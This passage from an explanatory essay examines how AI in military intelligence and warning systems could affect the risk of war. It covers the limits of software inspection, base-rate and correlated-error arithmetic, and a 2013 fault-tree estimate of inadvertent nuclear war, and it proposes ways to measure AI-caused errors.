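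CNAS (2026) argues that Washington gains from offering talks on military AI even if the talks fail. Successful talks would lower the risk of war, and China would look unreasonable if it walked out. This is a fair argument for an American audience, but Chinese officials can read it too and may suspect the offer is a trap.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI agreements with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, and trained experts on either side could check the measurement. There is no comparable test for whether an AI system will behave dangerously, and methods for examining the inside of a model don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

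Software can also change after the inspectors leave. Suppose a missile battery's software has a setting that requires an officer's approval before each launch. Inspectors see on Monday that the setting is on, and on Tuesday a technician turns it off in seconds. Replacing a missile's warheads would take far longer, and a satellite might see the work.

Cryptography offers a partial remedy. Inspectors could record a hash of the approved software, a short string of characters computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. A year later, they could compute the hash again and compare the two without reading the code. A match would show that the file was the same, but not that the battery was running it.

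Showing a rival more of the software would make promises about it easier to check, but it would also help the rival defeat the system. If the US Air Force had shared its test of the program that failed on views from above, China would have learned which angle made its missiles hardest to recognise. Sharing only an overall accuracy figure would be safer, but China couldn't check it and might suspect that the Air Force had inflated it. Both governments could share their testing methods at less risk, because a method doesn't reveal where a particular model fails.

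For nuclear weapons, inspectors might have more success checking equipment than code. If a missile couldn't launch until two officers turned keys that physically completed a circuit, inspectors could trace the wiring, and removing the locks would take more work than changing a setting. Governments would still be reluctant to let a rival near their launch controls. The keys also wouldn't stop the officers from acting on a false warning from software elsewhere.

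## Why the risk is hard to put into numbers

Governments don't know how often their own warning software would mislead their leaders, and they wouldn't know how often a rival's software would mislead the rival's leaders even if they could read every line of its code. Simple arithmetic can answer parts of the question, but nobody has several of the figures it needs.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

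Suppose a warning system examines observations of a rival's bases, and 1 observation in 10,000 comes from a real preparation for attack. This share is the base rate, meaning how often an event occurs among all the cases examined, before anyone considers an alarm. The system detects 99% of the real preparations and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other observations. In a million observations, the results would be:

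| | Real preparation | No preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, or about 1 in 100. An official who hears that the system is "99% accurate" may think that an alarm has a 99% chance of being true, which is about 100 times too high.

The alarm is still useful because it raises the chance of a real preparation from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which is a good reason to order another satellite pass but not to mobilise. Detecting all 100 preparations would hardly change these odds, because the system would still produce the same 9,999 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms true.

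Engineers can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the system on ordinary days. But they have few real attack preparations on which to test detection, and almost no data from which to estimate the base rate, meaning how often the rival prepares attacks. Suppose an alarm is about 100 times as likely on a day when the rival is preparing an attack as on an ordinary day. If the rival prepares attacks on 1 day in 1,000, about 1 alarm in 11 will be true, but if it does so on 1 day in 100,000, only about 1 in 1,000 will be. Officials therefore need to know how often the rival prepares attacks to interpret an alarm, even though they bought the system largely to learn about those preparations.

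### What 1,000 uses without a failure prove

Suppose an army uses a target-recognition program 1,000 times and it never fails. If the program fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of the other uses, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^1000. This chance is 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

At the usual 95% confidence level, the clean record rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, or 3 failures in 1,000 targets. The true rate may be far lower.

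*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, must meet established risk thresholds before they enter defence systems. Showing that a program meets a strict threshold would take a lot of testing. If the program has never failed in testing, dividing 3 by the number of uses gives a rough upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses, an army would need about 300,000 uses without a failure.

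Someone also has to check whether each use succeeded. If the army investigates only 100 of its 1,000 strikes and finds no mistakes, it has 100 confirmed successes, and the limit rises to about 3%.

### Two checks that share one model

Suppose two agencies check the same intelligence report, and each misses 5% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of errors get past both, or 1 in 400. If both rely on one model and all their mistakes come from it, 5% of errors get past both, or 1 in 20, and the second agency catches nothing that the first missed.

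Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the two agencies' mistakes, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. Then

P(both miss) = 0.05² + *ρ* × 0.05 × 0.95.

| Correlation *ρ* | Errors that both agencies miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 almost triples the number of missed errors.

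Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI could repeat leaders' own assumptions to them with the authority of objective analysis. According to a summary of her essay, Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, she expects the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services to rely on the same foundation models, built from overlapping data. Their assessments could then agree because the same models produced them, which she calls "synthetic consensus".

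Her warning is a forecast and doesn't include a value for *ρ*. American agencies use a variety of systems, which is a reason to expect a low value, but different systems can contain the same commercial model. *AI in Government*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that technical and economic barriers are concentrating the development of the best models in a few companies. Models from separate companies may also make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same web pages.

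A single agency could even use one model to both write and check its judgments. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects that within a couple of years AI co-workers will "help draft key judgments" and compare drafts with the agency's standards. If the model that wrote a judgment also checks it, *ρ* may be close to 1.

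### Why a crisis upsets the figures

These calculations assume that the rates stay the same. In a crisis, both armies move more vehicles and send more messages, which causes the distribution shift that makes a model's test results unreliable. Suppose the warning system's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%. Real preparations also become more likely, but nobody knows by how much. If 1 observation in 1,000 now comes from a real preparation, about 2% of alarms are true; if 1 in 100 does, about 17% are. Officials would have to choose between these estimates during the crisis.

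Unlike rain or worn-out parts, a rival can also cause failures deliberately by finding a system's weaknesses. A system that detects 99% of launchers in a test may miss the other 1% because they stood under a certain kind of roof. If the rival discovers this, it can put every launcher under such a roof, and the detection rate falls towards zero although the software hasn't changed.

Governments keep most of their near misses secret. The public heard about the false report on the Chinese ship only because people talked to CNN, and an error that an analyst quietly corrects is unlikely to reach a journalist. The known cases are therefore a poor sample of all errors. They are probably more dramatic than average, and the number of harmless errors is unknown. Records also often omit AI's role, which is why people still disagree about how much it contributed to the strike in Minab.

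The step from a false belief to a war is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what particular people do. Suppose investigators established that AI gives a country's leaders ten false reports a year. The yearly risk of war would be about 1 in 100 if one such report in 1,000 leads to war, but about 1 in 100,000 if one in a million does.

Experts can disagree by even more than this. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who estimated in March 2022 how likely someone was to die from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

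Carnegie held three workshops in which 36 experts estimated how fictional crises set in 2029 would escalate. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants gave a probability for each step of escalation, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. The organisers found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty", which they attribute mainly to disagreement about how escalation works rather than to defects in forecasting. For instance, participants disagreed about whether a rival would put its nuclear forces on alert before or after another 100 people had died.

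Averaging different people's estimates would hide their disagreement. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of May 2011, when President Obama's advisers looked at much the same intelligence and differed over whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. She imagines an AI system merging their views into a probability of 63.7%. The figure looks precise, but the president would no longer see which evidence each adviser had believed.

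The same false report may also be more dangerous in one place than another. SIPRI lists declared nuclear policies, alliances and geography among the things that affect escalation. India and Pakistan are so close that fallout could drift back over the attacker, which is a reason for restraint, but missiles would arrive sooner, which leaves less time to discover a mistake. Researchers therefore can't simply apply an estimate for the United States and Russia to India and Pakistan.

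### An attempt to estimate nuclear war by false alarm

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because it wrongly believed the other had attacked. They call this inadvertent nuclear war. It differs from the inadvertent escalation in RAND's study, in which a state misjudges how its rival will see a deliberate act.

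They began with the steps in the American warning system:

1. One type of sensor reports a possible missile launch, and operators hold a conference to examine it.
2. If another type of sensor confirms the report, they hold a more serious conference.
3. If confidence is high, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch before the incoming missiles could disrupt a response.

In a crisis, the researchers assumed, an alarm from one type of sensor could go straight to the president if nobody explained it in time. They arranged these possibilities in a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. If alarms of type *i* occur *x*ᵢ times a year, and each needs several further failures with probabilities *p*ᵢⱼ to end in a launch, the yearly rate of launches is

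*x* = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ × Πⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ),

and the chance of at least one launch in a year is 1 − e^(−*x*).

They took the alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983, when operators held between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences a year and either none or two of the more serious kind. They estimated that the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis was most likely 2% and at most 6%, and based its length (13 to 30 days) on the Cuban missile crisis. They also included nuclear terrorism that a government might mistake for an attack by the other country. A computer then drew random values from these ranges 10,000 times.

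| Assumption about leaders | Average chance per year | Median | Range covering 90% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| They might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| They would believe one only during a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The range in the first row is very wide. If the yearly chance stayed constant for 50 years, 0.02% a year would give a total chance of about 1%, and 7% a year would give about 97%. History does little to narrow the range. The researchers counted 37 years without such a war, but by the same arithmetic as for the 1,000 clean uses, that record rules out only yearly rates above 8%.

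The chance that a leader would launch is especially uncertain. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered launching in response to a false alarm, the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995. For failures that had never occurred, they first treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the cases without a failure. After *n* such cases, the average probability is 1/(*n* + 2). With only one case, the result is one in three, which depends more on the starting assumption than on Yeltsin's decision not to launch.

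With this method, if false alarms had been half as common, the estimated risk would fall by less than half, because there would also be fewer past alarms as evidence that crews handle them safely.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes Russian procedures work much like American ones. It also uses alarm data three decades old, because NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, had released none since the mid-1980s. They thought some of their inputs were probably too high, but that the model could still underestimate the total risk because it left out many kinds of failure. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

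Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* criticises such numbers in general, though not this paper in particular. It argues that past frequencies are useless for such a rare event, and that nobody can settle which subjective estimate is right. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in 100. Outsiders also hear a leader's public threats but not the private efforts to calm a crisis, so they may overestimate the danger. Brookings recommends studying how a war could start and working to prevent it from starting in those ways, without assigning probabilities.

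Martin Hellman, an engineer who has long argued for analysing nuclear risk, replies that even an estimate within a factor of 10 or 100 can be useful. This is fair, since a risk of 1% a year calls for much more urgent action than one of 1 in 100 million. But the top of Barrett and colleagues' main range is 350 times the bottom, and Hellman concedes that crises are harder to model than a cooling pump, which either works or doesn't.

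Comparisons between policies may be more reliable than estimates of total risk. In the model, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If the assumed chance of a launch is double the true value, both figures are too high by about the same factor, and the policy still cuts the risk by about two thirds. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that such relative results may be more useful to decision-makers, but notes that analysts generally need an absolute figure to start from. *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out a more detailed model but does not estimate the probability.

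The 2013 model does not account for AI separately. Adding it would require knowing how AI changes the number of false alarms, the time people need to explain one, and a leader's readiness to believe it. Some of these effects could raise the estimated risk while others lower it. Software that explained most alarms within a minute would lower the estimate, but leaders who had watched it succeed for years might be more likely to believe one of its rare mistakes.

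### The case that AI reduces misperception

A fair estimate would also count the mistakes that AI prevents, since people make serious errors without it. The United States wrongly accused the Chinese ship Yinhe of carrying chemical weapons ingredients, and later bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, both without machine learning. In 1962 the CIA greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba.

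AI can examine far more material than people can. Townhall's *The Intelligence Community's Strategic Imperative* (2025), an article in favour of using AI for warning, says there is now more public data than analysts can handle. If a team of ten can study 200 sites a day and a rival has 5,000, the team sees each site about once every 25 days. Software that checked every site daily might notice that the "launchers" at a depot had been towed in, a sign that they may be decoys. Lawfare makes a similar argument for using AI in the White House, where a president handles even more data and complexity than the head of a large company.

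Speed can also make decisions more careful. A program could compare a suspicious radar track with every announced rocket launch in seconds, or check 1,000 target records against recent photographs overnight. That would leave people more time for the few cases that don't match. Software also doesn't get tired, and it won't swap two digits while copying coordinates, the kind of small mistake that can kill people.

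AI could also give its users counterarguments. According to Head Topics, Yarhi-Milo wants systems that produce the strongest competing explanations and separate facts from inferences. The National Academies suggest AI might be used to challenge human judgment during wargames. This might help a government whose officials all fear the same rival, although according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), AI could either reduce groupthink or worsen it.

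Parts of this case have good replies. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* points out that an agency can have plenty of data and still lack the data it needs, because countries such as North Korea are hard to spy on. AI also helps people produce false videos and documents, which then have to be checked. Wider coverage also brings more false alarms. If a system with a 1% false-alarm rate watches 5,000 quiet sites a day instead of 200, it raises about 50 false alarms a day instead of 2.

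These replies don't show that AI makes matters worse overall. An invented example shows what a fair comparison would need:

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and twice as many reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per month | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Old kinds of error that remain | 50 | 15 | 30 |
| New errors caused by AI | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Total errors | 50 | 30 | 60 |

With the same number of reports, AI prevents 35 errors and causes 15, so the agency is better off. But the 15 new errors can make headlines, while nobody can identify the 35 that were prevented. If analysts use the time they save to write twice as many reports, the total number of errors rises, even though each report is more reliable. The totals also count all errors equally, though one false report of a nuclear cargo could do more harm than 35 misspelt place names.

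To measure how AI changes the risk of misreading another state, a government would have to know how often its analysts would have been wrong about the same events without AI. No public study appears to have made this comparison for real intelligence work. A government can't rerun a crisis without AI, and few agencies seem to have counted their errors carefully before AI arrived. Simulated games can compare models with people, but not with what officials would have decided in an actual crisis. Claims that AI has made war more or less likely therefore rest on judgement rather than measurement.

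### What could be measured

Governments could still measure how often AI misleads their own staff. The simplest source would be incident reports, including reports of errors that someone caught in time. American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976. Analysts could likewise report what the system claimed, what turned out to be true, how widely the claim spread and what made someone check it. Staff will report more if they don't expect punishment, so a rise in reports may reflect greater willingness to report rather than more errors. Agencies also need to count how often the system is used, because 20 incidents in 1,000 uses is a much higher rate than 20 in a million.

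Agencies can estimate how many errors they missed by having two reviewers separately read the same month's reports. Suppose the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 12 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 12 of the second's 30, or 40%, so her 40 errors are probably about 40% of the total. That suggests about 100 errors, of which the reviewers found 58 and missed 42. But if both reviewers used the same model, they would tend to find the same errors. With 24 errors on both lists, they would have found 46 in all and the estimated total would fall to 50, so the agency would wrongly believe it had missed only 4.

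Realistic trials could supply part of the missing comparison. An agency could give analysts old case files with known answers, let a random half of the analysts use AI, and compare the two groups' mistakes, speed and confidence. The files should include outdated records, decoys and cases in which the AI is wrong. It would take a lot of work, but the agency could collect the roughly 1,500 assessments per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 3%.

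Such trials should measure more than accuracy. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, lists assessing confidence and bringing out dissent among an analyst's main tasks. A group that made slightly fewer mistakes but whose members stopped disagreeing with each other might do worse in a real crisis. Organisers would also need cases that were not in the model's training data, or it might just reproduce the answers. Newly opened archives could provide such cases. Scouras, who edited a study of nuclear risk at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, recommends revisiting past close calls as new records become available.

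Logs would show what part AI played in an assessment. Carvão and Adler, in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, want agencies to document the model, its version, the prompts and any validation. An intelligence service could add the sources the model retrieved and the changes the analyst made. Software can record most of this automatically. If several agencies kept compatible logs, they could also see how often seemingly independent assessments used the same model, and test how often their models made the same mistakes.

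Complete logs would be valuable to a foreign spy, and analysts who feel watched may turn to chatbots that keep no official record. Yearly totals would reveal much less. For example, American false-alarm figures from 1977 to 1983 are public, and a reader can learn from them how often the warning crews had to meet, but not how to fool a radar.
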